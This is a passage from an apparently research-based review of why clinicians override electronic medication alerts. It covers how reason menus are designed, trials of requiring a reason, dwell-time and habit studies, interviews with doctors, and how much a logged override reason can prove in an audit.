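The typed reasons were much harder to count because they contained many spelling errors and physicians expressed "will monitor as recommended", a single option on the Boston clinics' menu, in 209 different ways.

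The 46% is hard to interpret because it comes from comparing two sites rather than two answers from the same physician to the same alert. The sites presumably had different patients, staff and habits, any of which could have produced different reasons. The recorded reasons would differ somewhat even between two hospitals with identical menus, and a study of two sites with different forms can't measure how much. A mismatch also doesn't establish which answer was false. The finding about missing options is more secure, because a coded log can't contain a reason that the list leaves out, whoever the physicians are.

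### Lists that fit the alert

A set list of reasons can give pharmacists better explanations than free text, even though free text lets prescribers say more. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, had 20 prescribers use two designs in a simulated prescribing system. The original design asked for a typed reason, and the new one offered a set list. The researchers varied which design came first, so that practice would not favor either one. By criteria they had set beforehand, the number of clinically appropriate reasons rose by a median of three with the new design.

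Prescribers also rated the new design as more efficient, though five had trouble finding it at first and three thought they could not override the alert. Russ and colleagues had changed the timing and navigation as well as the text entry, so the list may not account for all of the improvement. If the options on the list already met the researchers' criteria, prescribers who chose from it were almost certain to give appropriate reasons.

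A hospital that already has a list can tailor it. Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues (2015), in *Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts*, reported that customized reasons were more appropriate. ("Acknowledgement reason" is another name for an override reason.)

Some of the gain from a tailored list would appear even if clinicians clicked at random. Suppose that a general list has ten options, only four of which make sense for an interaction alert. With random clicking, about 40% of the recorded reasons will fit the alert. If the hospital deletes the other six options, the figure rises to 100%. The shorter list is better because it keeps absurd statements out of the record, but the increase doesn't show whether the reasons are true. To find that out, reviewers would have to check charts before and after the change, using the kind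 of test that Slight and colleagues applied in Boston.

### Position, defaults and length

It is plausible that clinicians pick whatever is at the top of the list, and many people who work on alerts believe it, but the belief rests on inference. Wright and colleagues suggest only that it "may" happen, by analogy with the spaces and random characters that users type into required text fields. The irrelevant answers in their ten-site counts show that some clinicians chose carelessly, but not that they chose the top item. The US pharmacists preferred the first of their four buttons, but this is weak evidence too, because that button was also the vaguest.

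Designers have a good reason to put the most common override reason first, so the popularity of the top item doesn't show whether its position affects clinicians' choices. A hospital could test this by showing different clinicians the same options in different orders. If an option's share fell when it moved from first place to fourth, the drop would measure the effect of position.

Moving an option up a menu doesn't always lead clinicians to choose it more often. When one intensive care unit moved lactated Ringer's, an intravenous fluid, above normal saline in its admission orders, orders for lactated Ringer's fell from 17% to 4%. Whatever caused the drop, clinicians there weren't simply choosing the first fluid on the list. They may behave differently with override reasons, where a wrong choice seems to have no consequences.

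A default is an option that the software has already selected when the alert appears. In other settings, such as retirement savings plans, many people keep the default. Many clinicians would probably do the same with a default override reason, and nobody could tell from the log whether a clinician agreed with it or pressed "accept" without reading. The physicians in Alabama who admitted to picking a meaningless reason mentioned the default as an example, though only in informal conversations. A hospital that wants to know what clinicians think should leave every option unselected.

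The evidence on list length is also indirect. Wright and colleagues argue that users faced with a long list may pick at random or, if they can, give no reason. Yet among the eight sites where reasons were optional, the two with three options had the lowest and highest completion rates. Medical Economics (2025) reports a trial in which 402 US primary care physicians responded to clinical scenarios. Physicians whose prompt offered two or more suitable alternative treatments chose an alternative 62% of the time, against 44% for those offered one. Offering more than two brought no further improvement. Choosing a treatment is different from explaining an override, so the trial only modestly supports short lists of reasons.

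### Requiring a reason

One purpose of asking for a reason is to make prescribers think again. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this with 1,963 clinicians between August 2006 and December 2007 in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. The alert warned against combining warfarin with an NSAID, since both raise the risk of bleeding. The control group saw a commercial alert that needed no response, while the other clinicians saw a customized alert that they had to answer. According to a copy of the trial's registration hosted by Veeva, the prescriber had to pause and enter a "reason for override".

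The alerts were meant to stop clinicians from reordering the drug that had triggered them. Clinicians did not reorder it after 114 of 464 customized alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%), so requiring a reason had no visible benefit. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customized alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), so the true effect could be anything from cutting the odds by almost a third to doubling them. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but a small one is still possible. It measured what clinicians ordered, so it doesn't show whether their reasons were accurate.

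Much stronger pressure does change orders. In another trial, Strom's team tested a "nearly hard stop" alert about prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the family doctor's case. According to Penn Medicine, this type of alert blocks the order unless the clinician certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs both drugs. Clinicians did not reorder within ten minutes after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in a control group that had only the existing pharmacist intervention. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately.

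The two trials had different control groups and drug pairs, so they can't isolate the effect of inconvenience. But they suggest that a prescriber who has decided on a drug will readily supply a reason if the software requires nothing else.

A broader review, *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019), examined 39 articles on how often prescribers accepted an alert's advice. It similarly found that requiring a reason did not appear to raise acceptance. The only change that did was matching alerts to clinical roles, for example by sending some of them to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber. The finding about required reasons is weaker than a trial result because it comes from inspecting a plot of a small set of studies, many of which tested several features at once.

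Requiring an answer clearly produces more answers. *Randomized Comparison of Electronic Health Record Alert Types in Eliciting Responses* describes an alert for patients with gynecologic cancers, which asked, "Would you be surprised if the patient passed away in the next 6 months?" If the clinician answered "No," the alert prompted them to discuss the patient's goals of care, document the conversation and consider a referral to palliative care. The last digit of the patient's record number determined which of three versions appeared. One required an answer when the clinician opened the chart, another required an answer before the clinician closed it, and the third was a small banner that the clinician could ignore.

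| Version | Visits | Visits with a yes or no | Responses that were yes or no | "No" among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required on opening | 521 | 494 (94.8%) | 515 of 757 (68.0%) | 53 (10.3%) |
| Required before closing | 677 | 610 (90.1%) | 616 of 697 (88.4%) | 43 (7.0%) |
| Optional banner | 588 | 116 (19.7%) | 118 of 120 (98.3%) | 16 (13.6%) |

The remaining responses were deferrals, made with a button labeled "Show me this next time". Nearly everyone who responded to the optional banner gave a real answer, but that doesn't necessarily mean optional questions get better answers. The researchers intended the deferral button only for the required versions, and clinicians who weren't ready to answer the banner could ignore it without being counted in the table. The optional version also missed most of the patients it was meant to find, with 16 answers of "No" in 588 visits, compared with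 53 in 521 when clinicians had to answer on opening the chart.

The deferral button may have protected the quality of the other answers, since some clinicians might have guessed without it. Clinicians deferred at first in 31.7% of visits when they opened the chart, but they eventually answered yes or no in most of those visits. Prescribers at Veterans Affairs had no deferral button for critical alerts, and they left more than half of the required fields blank.

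The timing of the question may also have changed the answer. Patients were randomly assigned to a version, so the groups should have been about equally ill, but clinicians answered "No" less often when they had to respond before closing the chart. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have been less willing to flag a patient who might already have left. If so, they were less likely to give that answer because it meant more work. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the alerts concerned the patients of only 15 clinicians. These results don't include which patients died, so they can't show whether the answers were correct predictions.

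### Reasons that trigger an action

Choosing "will monitor" usually places no order. Only one of the ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied let prescribers order precautions from within the alert, and only for a few interactions. Some systems did not let prescribers stop the patient's existing drug from within the alert. In those systems, a prescriber who wanted to replace the old drug with the new one had to override the warning, promise to stop the old drug, and then remember to do it.

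Putting an order button near the list of override reasons is probably not enough to make prescribers follow through on monitoring. The Boston clinics' alerts let prescribers order blood tests, yet reviewers could not confirm most of the promises to monitor that they checked. A prescriber could choose monitoring as the reason without ordering a test.

The software could link the override reason to the order. When the prescriber selects "Check INR on Friday", the same click would order the blood test. The reason would then describe something already done, and the hospital could confirm it by searching for the order instead of paying a pharmacist to read charts. The hospital could also count how many of those tests produced a result. The patient might still miss the appointment, and somebody would still have to read the result and act on it, but the hospital could see when one of these steps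 failed.

The same approach works for errors in the record. The older software at Rehr and colleagues' hospital, for example, offered to delete a disputed allergy. Deleting an allergy needs more care than ordering a blood test, because a clinician who hurriedly removes a real allergy also removes every future warning about it. The software could prompt the clinician for evidence and keep the old entry in the patient's history.

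A careless answer also has worse consequences when the options are actions. A random click on "will monitor" puts a false statement in the log, while one on "Check INR on Friday" may send a patient for a needless blood test. Some clinicians would read more carefully for that reason. Others might avoid the option because it creates work, as may have happened with the question about prognosis.

Hussain and colleagues did not find that shortcuts for corrective actions clearly increased acceptance of alerts. They also warn that if researchers count only clicks inside the alert, a shortcut can seem to improve acceptance when it has merely moved a dose change from the prescribing screen to the alert. Searching the chart for the change, wherever the prescriber made it, avoids this problem, but it can count changes that the prescriber would have made without the alert. They do not count an intention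 to monitor as acceptance, because follow-through was low in Boston. The main argument for override reasons that trigger actions is therefore that they make promises, such as monitoring a patient, easier to keep and to check.

### What Wright and colleagues recommend

Wright and colleagues describe an ideal interaction alert, which would:

- interrupt prescribers for severe interactions, and show milder ones passively or not at all;
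- display relevant data, such as the latest INR, and use them to decide whether the alert is still needed;
- let the prescriber order monitoring or adjust a dose from the alert;
- let the prescriber cancel the new drug or stop the existing one;
- offer a small number of accurate reasons written for that drug pair;
- accept a coded reason, a comment or both, and store them where colleagues can see them;
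- send the reasoning to the nurse or pharmacist, and require a prescriber who defers to a colleague to name that person, who must then approve the order;
- let the prescriber send feedback to the people who maintain the alert, who should reply promptly.

They also want the short list to cover every relevant category from their card sort. Eleven of the twelve categories are relevant to drug interactions, and these are hard to cover with so few options. The other recommendations make this easier. A button for stopping the old drug replaces "Order this agent, will stop other drug", and a comment field replaces "See comments". If the software checks for a recent test before showing the alert, fewer prescribers will need to answer that the interaction is insignificant.

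These recommendations come from expert judgment about the ten sites' lists and totals, and no trial has compared an alert that follows all eight with an ordinary one. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that following them would be expensive, and suggest starting with a short list of dangerous combinations, such as the 7 drug pairs for adults and 19 for children that other researchers had identified. Vendors of drug databases could supply the monitoring advice in coded form, so each hospital wouldn't have to write its own.

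A list of override reasons that covers every situation takes longer to read, while a short one forces some prescribers to pick a slightly wrong reason or type their own. At Site 6 in the ten-site study, prescribers gave 1,335,764 mandatory reasons in a year, so one extra second per reason would have taken about 371 hours. It seems more sensible to spend that time on the few interactions where the answer affects the patient's care than to spread it over every alert.

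### Rewriting a list for warfarin and an antibiotic

Suppose a hospital uses one list of ten reasons for all its medication alerts, including the warning about warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Every wording in the list comes from the ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied.

| Old option | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction noted, will take precautions | Does not specify the precaution | An INR order with a date |
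| Have adjusted or will adjust dose | Mixes a completed action with a plan, and omits the drug | A new warfarin dose and an INR order |
| Benefit outweighs risk | Could be true, but the patient still needs an INR check | None |
| Clinical Judgement | Explains nothing | None |
| Patient tolerated before | Past tolerance does not remove the need for a check | None; the alert can show past prescriptions |
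| Not applicable | Does not explain why | A comment, or a correction to the medication list |
| Defer to primary physician | May not notify the physician | A named person who must accept |
| Patient is NOT Pregnant | Answers a different alert | None |
| Allergy entered in error | Answers a different alert | None |
| Other (free text) | Useful for exceptions | Kept |

The new alert would show the latest INR and any test already scheduled. Separate buttons would let the prescriber cancel the antibiotic, or remove warfarin from the medication list if the patient no longer takes it. A prescriber who wants to continue both drugs would have four options:

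| New option | What the software does | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Check INR on [date] | Orders the test, or links to one already scheduled | The order and the result |
| Lower warfarin to [dose] and check INR on [date] | Changes the prescription and orders the test | The new dose, the order and the result |
| [Person or clinic] will manage the INR | Sends a request that the recipient must accept | Who accepted it, and when |
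| Other: [comment] | Stores the comment and shows it to the pharmacist | Any facts in the comment |

The family doctor who typed "Took both last year without trouble. Will check INR Friday" would now choose the first option and enter Friday's date. She would no longer need to mention last year, which she had misremembered. Her patient's blood test would be on order before she closed the alert.

The new list would give the hospital less information about why prescribers prefer this antibiotic to another, because it omits "Benefit outweighs risk" and "Patient tolerated before". Neither reason explained much, and the software can look up past prescriptions. The hospital should also watch how often prescribers cancel the INR order soon after placing it. Frequent cancellations would suggest that people were choosing that option just to get past the alert.

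Selecting "Other" should let the prescription through immediately, even if the prescriber leaves the comment blank. A blank comment is a poor record, but in the trial of the nearly hard stop, which involved these same two drugs, some patients could not safely wait for either drug.

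## Whether clinicians think before they answer: timing, observation and interviews

A doctor who overrides an alert in two seconds may have ignored it, or she may have recognized a warning she has considered many times before. If she picks "Will monitor" as her reason, the log looks the same either way. Researchers have tried to tell the two cases apart by timing responses, watching doctors at work and asking them to explain what they did.

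### Overriding as a habit

Researchers often take a high override rate as a sign that an alert is irrelevant. *Alert override as a habitual behavior* argues that this interpretation assumes clinicians read and judged the alert, which is unlikely when they are overloaded. The paper proposes instead that clinicians come to dismiss alerts automatically when they see them.

In psychology, a behavior can be frequent without being a habit. *What is habit and how can it be used* (Gardner, 2024) treats a habit as a learned link between a cue and a behavior, so that the cue triggers the behavior automatically. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that cues such as places, times of day and earlier actions in a sequence can do this even when the person has no active goal.

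Earlier actions are the cues that matter most for override reasons. If a doctor always clicks "override", then the same reason, then "accept", each click can become the cue for the next. Choosing the reason would then be part of the habit, and requiring it would add a click without making the doctor think.

The habit account grew out of watching doctors prescribe on ward rounds. Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, recall that about half of the medication orders they observed triggered at least one alert, and that doctors rarely read the content. Santucci, Day and Baysari, in *Evaluation of hospital-wide computerised decision support in an intensive care unit*, report on about 62 hours of shadowing 20 doctors in Sydney. The doctors read fewer than half of 166 alerts and changed an order after four. An observer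 can see when a doctor doesn't look at an alert, but can't tell how much a doctor takes in from a glance.

On ward rounds, the doctor at the keyboard may be entering somebody else's decision, so a junior doctor who selects "Benefit outweighs risk" may be recording a judgment that she did not make and has not heard anyone explain. HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a news summary of an earlier observational study, reports that doctors on rounds nearly always ignored alerts and never raised them with colleagues. The researchers suspected that junior doctors read more alerts when no senior doctor is present.

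### Recognition of a familiar alert

A fast override can also come from expertise. A kidney specialist who has seen the same warning about the same two drugs a hundred times doesn't need to read it again. She may also have weighed the interaction before she entered the order. Regenstrief Institute's *How clinicians make real-world decisions about drug-drug interactions* points out that clinicians draw on their own knowledge, colleagues and reference works as well as alerts.

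The best evidence for this reading comes from Horsky, Aarts and Verheul (2017), in *Clinical reasoning in the context of active decision support during medication prescribing*. They asked 32 clinicians, who used five record systems in two countries, to think aloud while entering six orders each, and analyzed 171 prescribing decisions. After high-severity alerts, clinicians mostly tried to reduce the risk, in 40% of cases by monitoring the patient or adjusting a dose. After low-severity alerts, they left the prescription unchanged 71% of the time, when they felt confident that the patient would tolerate the drugs and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Horsky and colleagues describe the reasoning behind declined alerts as "sometimes brief but often complex".

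These are recognizably the same reasons that hospital menus list, so the menus at least include things that clinicians consider. But having to narrate every decision almost forces a person to think about it. The study shows that clinicians can reason about alerts when someone is listening, but not how often they do so in busy everyday work.

Both accounts predict that clinicians will override alerts quickly and get faster with practice. Their predictions differ when something important changes but the alert looks the same. An expert should notice that this patient's potassium is already high and stop, whereas a doctor acting from habit would click as usual. Psychologists test for habits in a similar way, by changing the situation so that the usual response no longer achieves anything and seeing whether the person carries on.

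A version of this test happened by accident at the Belgian hospital in Leuven. Prescribers typed their usual "no concurrent therapy" even for the few patients who really were due to get two blood thinners at once, apparently out of habit. However, nobody counted the orders that prescribers canceled after spotting a real overlap, so the rate at which they missed real overlaps is unknown.

### How long alerts stay open

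Dwell time is the number of seconds between an alert appearing and the clinician closing it. The software can record both moments, so researchers can measure dwell time for a million alerts without interrupting anyone.

The largest study of this kind, *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019), covers the 75 most common interruptive alerts in Duke University's health system in North Carolina between June 2015 and November 2016. These alerts appeared 1,226,644 times to 3,796 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers recorded times to a tenth of a second and excluded any alert that stayed open for more than ten minutes, assuming the clinician had gone to do something else.

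| | Hospital inpatients | Outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time, all alerts | 2.4 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Closed in under 2 seconds | 26.4% | 9.0% |
| Closed in under 3 seconds | 67.4% | 38.8% |
| Closed in under 4 seconds | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| Median when one click was enough | 2.2 to 2.3 seconds | 3.5 to 3.6 seconds |
| Median when the clinician had to type a reply or choose from a menu | 7.1 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

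The study left out drug interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, the subject of most research on override reasons, because the software could not time them accurately. Baysari and colleagues cite a study of more than 100,000 medication alerts at a US children's hospital, where clinicians spent a median of 8 seconds on each alert. They spent 7 seconds on alerts that came up often and 11 on those that appeared only once.

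At Duke, clinicians spent a median of 5.2 seconds on alerts about patient safety and 2.6 seconds on other alerts. They may have taken the safety alerts more seriously, but the researchers offer two other explanations: safety alerts were rare, so clinicians knew them less well, and more of them required typing or a change to the order.

The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month, but the most exposed 5% averaged 169. If exposure alone created the habit, this group should have been much faster. The paper's totals imply that they averaged about 4.7 seconds per alert, compared with 4.9 for everyone else. The comparison is rough, because the heavily exposed group probably saw a different mix of alerts and a few very long times can raise an average.

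Repetition of one alert had a clearer effect. During the study, Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure that asked clinicians to choose or type an explanation of what they intended to do. The median response time was 10 seconds for the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third and stayed there. This result is the most relevant to override reasons because the response time includes the time spent giving a reason. Clinicians may have stopped reading the alert, or they may have learned where everything was on the screen.

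### Measuring the strength of a habit

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, tested the habit account on a single alert at a hospital campus in Singapore. The alert reminded physicians to consider removing a urinary catheter that had been in place for a long time. They could order its removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert without explanation. A dismissed alert came back the next time they opened the patient's record.

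From March 2017 to December 2018, 1,152 physicians dismissed 91% of 66,049 of these alerts. They dismissed 57% of all the alerts in under two seconds and 13% in under one. The average time to deal with an alert fell from 5.9 seconds at a physician's first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth. Interns, residents, fellows and senior specialists showed much the same pattern.

To put a number on habit, the researchers gave every physician a score, H, which started at 0 and changed after each alert:

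H(new) = H(old) + α × (a − H(old))

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With α at 0.05, one of the three values they tried, ten dismissals in a row raise the score to 0.40 and sixty raise it to 0.95. The odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α, when the score was one standard deviation higher. Physicians with higher scores also tended to respond faster.

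The score is a weighted average of the physician's past responses, with recent alerts counting most. A physician who read the alert carefully five times, decided it was useless and dismissed it from then on would score as high as one who had never read it. Wang and colleagues accept that their data can't isolate habit as the cause.

A detail of the design supports them somewhat better than the score does. Giving a reason stopped the alert for that patient, and physicians saw it about eight times per patient on average. One answer could have spared them several interruptions, yet they mostly kept dismissing the alert. But a physician not responsible for the catheter might sensibly have left the answer to a colleague, because answering properly meant assessing the patient.

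### Comparing the seconds with the words

Adults typically read silently at around 240 words a minute, or four words a second. The guideline text in the Singapore alert is one 18-word sentence, which takes about four and a half seconds to read at that speed. Physicians had time to read it the first time they saw the alert. By the sixtieth time, they had time for about ten words, and when they closed the alert in under two seconds, they could have read eight at most.

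Reading the menu of reasons takes time as well. The five options in the Boston clinics' software also total 18 words, so a prescriber would need about nine seconds to read a one-sentence warning and all five options before moving the mouse. Duke clinicians first spent a similar time, 10 seconds, on the blood pressure alert. They later settled at 6 seconds, which would be too short to read that much text but long enough for someone who already knew the menu to glance at the patient's blood pressure and pick an answer.

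The timing is good evidence that clinicians often don't read the whole alert, but much weaker evidence that they don't think. The Singapore alert used the same sentence every time, so a physician seeing it for the sixtieth time had nothing to gain from reading it again. She needed to know whether this patient still needed the catheter, and she may have known that before the alert appeared.

Researchers who count ignored alerts sometimes assume a cutoff time. *Workload and workflow implications associated with the use of electronic clinical decision support tools*, a review of research in general practice, describes a study whose researchers assumed that physicians had clicked away any reminder open for less than three seconds. Under that rule, two thirds of inpatient alerts at Duke would count as ignored. The Duke researchers thought that many of the alerts closed in under two seconds were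 probably dismissed out of habit, but allowed that clinicians might recognize and process a familiar alert in that time.

### Short times, long times and wrong answers

Baysari and colleagues ran a related experiment with 127 students instead of clinicians, none of whom had used a prescribing system before. To conceal the purpose, they told the students that the study was about usability. Each student entered 60 orders as quickly as possible, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of them. Everyone then entered another 20 orders and saw the same ten alerts. Five flagged a real error, so the student should have canceled the order, and the other five were irrelevant.

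| Alerts in the first round | Median dwell time in the second round | Correct responses in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of orders | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% of orders | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% of orders | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts seem to have become quicker at finding the part that mattered. Baysari and colleagues suggest instead that these students learned that reading the alerts was unnecessary. That explanation doesn't fit the accuracy figures well, because a student who overrode everything without reading would have been right only half the time, and all three groups did far better. Across all the alerts, dwell time was unrelated to whether the response was correct.

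This shows that dwell time can fall because clinicians become more skilled. But even the fastest group took several times as long as two seconds, so the result isn't evidence that clinicians think before overriding an alert in two seconds.

Long dwell times are just as ambiguous. A nurse may interrupt with a question while an alert is open, and at Duke an alert left open for nine minutes would have counted as nine minutes of dwell time. A confusing alert also stays open longer than a clear one. Dwell time also leaves out anything that happens after the alert closes, so a doctor who dismisses it at once and then looks up the patient's potassium will appear to have given it no thought. Baysari and colleagues mention an observational study in which some prescribers overrode an alert and then discussed the information with the patient.

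A hospital could learn more by changing the number of alerts and measuring how long clinicians then spend on each one. In *Think time*, Schreiber, Gregoire and colleagues (2017) studied clinicians' behavior after a reduction in drug interaction alerts. If clinicians had been rushing because there were too many alerts, they might spend longer on those that remain. But they could keep rushing out of habit, and the remaining alerts would differ from those removed, which could also affect the times. Calling this interval "think time" also assumes that the clinician was thinking, when a timer records only how long the alert was open.

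### What doctors say about their own clicks

In interviews, doctors describe dismissing alerts both out of habit and because they recognize them. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospital sites between August 2024 and March 2025. One called the process "so mindless", then explained that they identified each alert by type before canceling it: "it's an ECG one, cancel". Many felt they could recognize alerts quickly and accurately from a title, color or layout, and did not find this tiring.

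A clinician can recognize a type of alert without judging whether it matters for the patient. Another doctor said they would read an alert the first time, but by the next day would know only that it was irrelevant to them and would have forgotten "which drugs are even mentioned". To recognize an alert as an expert would, a doctor has to know which drugs it involves. A third doctor said that allergy and interaction alerts often look alike, and that telling them apart takes longer.

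Some doctors did not know how they were supposed to respond to alerts, and one explained, "you just choose something that makes sense". Another said that when they were more junior, they often selected "advice ignored" without really understanding why. One clicked through alerts when someone else had told them to prescribe the drug, as happens on ward rounds. Another welcomed mandatory reasons for important alerts because having to explain forced them at least to skim the text.

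Some doctors began paying attention to alerts again after changing roles or making a mistake, but went back to clicking through them once enough time had passed without trouble. This fits the psychological account of habit, since a new role removes some of the old cues.

Newton and colleagues conclude that response times and override rates can't measure alert fatigue on their own, and recommend asking clinicians as well. But if clinicians really do act without much awareness, they will have trouble describing what they did. The study had no logs or observations to compare with the interviews.

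Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including 15 clinicians who receive alerts. Of the about 444 clinicians they emailed, four agreed to take part. Participants suggested the other eleven, so the group may have had unusually strong opinions about alerts. One clinician said that when hurrying through patients and orders, "you might click through it because you're not paying as much attention".

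Others described giving the same explanation over and over. Opioids can cause itching, which some records list as an allergy, so each new order brings up the alert and the clinician has to repeat that the allergy isn't real. One clinician said the team sometimes wrote its rationale in a note to the pharmacy and the alert still appeared. Clinicians may think carefully about a reason like this the first time and enter it by reflex after that, but their original judgment may still be sound as long as the patient's condition stays the same.

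### Asking immediately after the override

The most direct way to find out whether a recorded reason was reflexive would be to ask the clinician why she overrode the alert moments after she did so, and compare her answer with the log. Very few studies seem to do this. Van der Sijs (2009) describes a simulation at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam that came close to this.

Eighteen residents, twelve from internal medicine and six from surgery, entered 36 orders for six fictional patients. The orders were designed to trigger 13 alerts, seven of which the residents should have overridden. They worked under time pressure in a noisy room with pagers going off while an observer took notes. An interviewer then asked how and why they had handled each alert. A panel of pharmacists, physicians and an informatics specialist had defined what counted as a correct action and a correct explanation.

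The residents incorrectly handled 63 (30%) of the 211 alerts that the researchers could assess. They took the wrong action for 51 and gave a wrong reason for 34. Some alerts involved both errors, so in 12 cases the residents must have taken the right action for a wrong reason. An override log or a review of the actions alone would not have revealed these cases.

Many of the wrong reasons were promises to monitor the wrong thing:

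| Drugs in the alert | What some residents said they would monitor | What the patient needed |
|---|---|---|
| Captopril, for a patient already on the diuretic furosemide | Kidney function, urine output or blood salts | A lower starting dose, because blood pressure could drop sharply |
| Tacrolimus and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | The level of tacrolimus in the blood | A heart tracing |
| Digoxin and an antacid | The level of digoxin in the blood | Doses several hours apart |

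On a menu of override reasons, each of these answers would have become "Will monitor". The residents had a plan and could explain it, so the reason would have been sincere and meaningful, but it would not have protected the patient. Van der Sijs suggests that software should check whether the right test was done instead of relying on the reason alone.

The captopril alert also comes close to testing whether residents respond from recognition or from habit. The interaction matters only when a doctor adds captopril for a patient who already takes the diuretic. In that hospital the alert was usually a false alarm, and residents were used to overriding it. In the simulation the danger was real, and 15 of the 18 residents handled the alert wrongly. Most could give a rule to justify their response, such as that the two drugs are a standard combination. They had recognized the alert but had learned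 the wrong rule about it from experience. The residents do not seem to have been clicking blindly, because all 18 dealt correctly with an order for a thousand times the intended dose of digoxin, and 15 of them corrected it before any alert appeared.

The researchers classed only about 5% of responses as automatic, meaning that the resident had not noticed the alert or could not explain their response. About four fifths of these were errors. Three residents missed a warning about an antidepressant and a painkiller because it replaced another warning on the same screen. One said, "I hit the button and suddenly it was gone".

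The 5% figure is probably too low for ordinary work. When in doubt, the researchers chose the more deliberate category. They also acknowledge that residents may have acted automatically and made up a reason when the interviewer asked for one. Only 19 of the 90 residents invited completed the test, and those least interested in prescribing probably stayed away. The simulation also could not show whether residents would have ordered the tests they mentioned.

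Neither van der Sijs nor Horsky and colleagues compared the spoken explanations with the reasons the same clinicians had entered in the software. A hospital could do this fairly cheaply. An interviewer would visit a random sample of prescribers within a few minutes of an override and, without revealing the logged reason, ask which drugs the alert had named, why they went ahead and, if they planned to monitor the patient, which test they would use. A match between the spoken and logged reasons would not prove that a prescriber had thought about the alert, because people can remember what they clicked and defend it. But a prescriber who had logged "Patient tolerated before" and could not name the drugs probably chose that reason without thinking about the alert.

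## Override reasons as evidence in audits, courts and regulation

Auditors and lawyers usually examine an override months or years later, when it is too late to ask the prescriber what she was thinking. They have the patient's chart and the alert log, which includes any reason she recorded. Whether these records are enough depends on what they want to prove.

### What a recorded reason can prove

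Take the alert about warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole again. An auditor might want to establish any of five claims about it, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. The software displayed the alert.
2. Someone answered it.
3. That person understood it, so they knew that the antibiotic could strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding.
4. They weighed the risk for this patient.
5. They acted on their answer, for instance by getting the INR checked.

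| Claim | Coded reason: "Will monitor" | Typed reason: "INR 2.3 today, recheck Friday" | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert displayed | Good support | Good support | Good support, if the log has an override |
| Alert answered | Good support | Good support | Shows only that someone closed it |
| Alert understood | Little support | Good support, since the comment names the right test | None |
| Risk weighed for this patient | Little support | Some support, if the INR really was 2.3 | None |
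| Action taken | None without the chart | None without the chart | None |

An override comment doesn't always prove that anyone answered the alert it is attached to, because some software copies one comment to several alerts, as it did at Veterans Affairs. The log also identifies the person who was logged in, but on a ward round someone else may have made the decision.

Proof that a doctor acted doesn't show that anyone weighed the risk. A patient on warfarin may have his INR checked on Friday only because he has it checked every Friday. A doctor can also weigh the risk and rightly do nothing, for example because the patient stopped taking warfarin last month but it is still on his medication list.

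### How much a reason changes the odds

A reviewer can usually only estimate how likely it is that the prescriber weighed the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital has 1,000 overrides, of which 300 involved real deliberation and 700 were reflexive. Clinicians chose a stock code, such as "Benefit outweighs risk", for 80% of the deliberated overrides and 70% of the reflexive ones. They typed a fact about the patient for 20% of the deliberated overrides and 1% of the reflexive ones, and left the reason blank for 15% and 25% respectively. Some overrides had both a code and a comment, so the categories overlap.

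| What the clinician recorded | Deliberated overrides | Reflexive overrides | Likelihood ratio | Probability of deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock code | 240 of 300 | 490 of 700 | 1.14 | 33% |
| Typed fact about the patient | 60 of 300 | 7 of 700 | 20 | 90% |
| Nothing | 45 of 300 | 175 of 700 | 0.6 | 20% |

Before looking at the reason, an auditor would put the probability that the clinician deliberated at 30%. A stock code raises it only to about 33%, because clinicians deliberated in 240 of the 730 overrides with a stock code. A typed fact raises it to about 90% (60 of 67 overrides). A blank lowers it to 20%, which is far from proof that the clinician didn't deliberate.

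The likelihood ratio measures how strongly each kind of record should change the auditor's mind. It is the share of deliberated overrides with that kind of record divided by the share of reflexive overrides with it. For the typed fact, the ratio is 20% divided by 1%, or 20. A ratio of 1 would mean that the record is equally common in both groups and therefore useless as evidence.

The auditor multiplies the ratio by the odds of deliberation estimated before seeing the record, which are 300 to 700, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 20 gives about 8.6 deliberated overrides for each reflexive one, or a probability of deliberation of about 90%. A stock code proves little because most prescribers in the example chose one, whether they were careful or careless.

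The final probability also depends on how often clinicians deliberate over overrides in general. If they had deliberated over only 10% of overrides, a typed fact would raise the probability to 69% and a stock code would raise it to 11%. Nobody seems to have measured this starting rate or the likelihood ratios for real alerts. A hospital could estimate them roughly by interviewing a sample of prescribers just after they override an alert.

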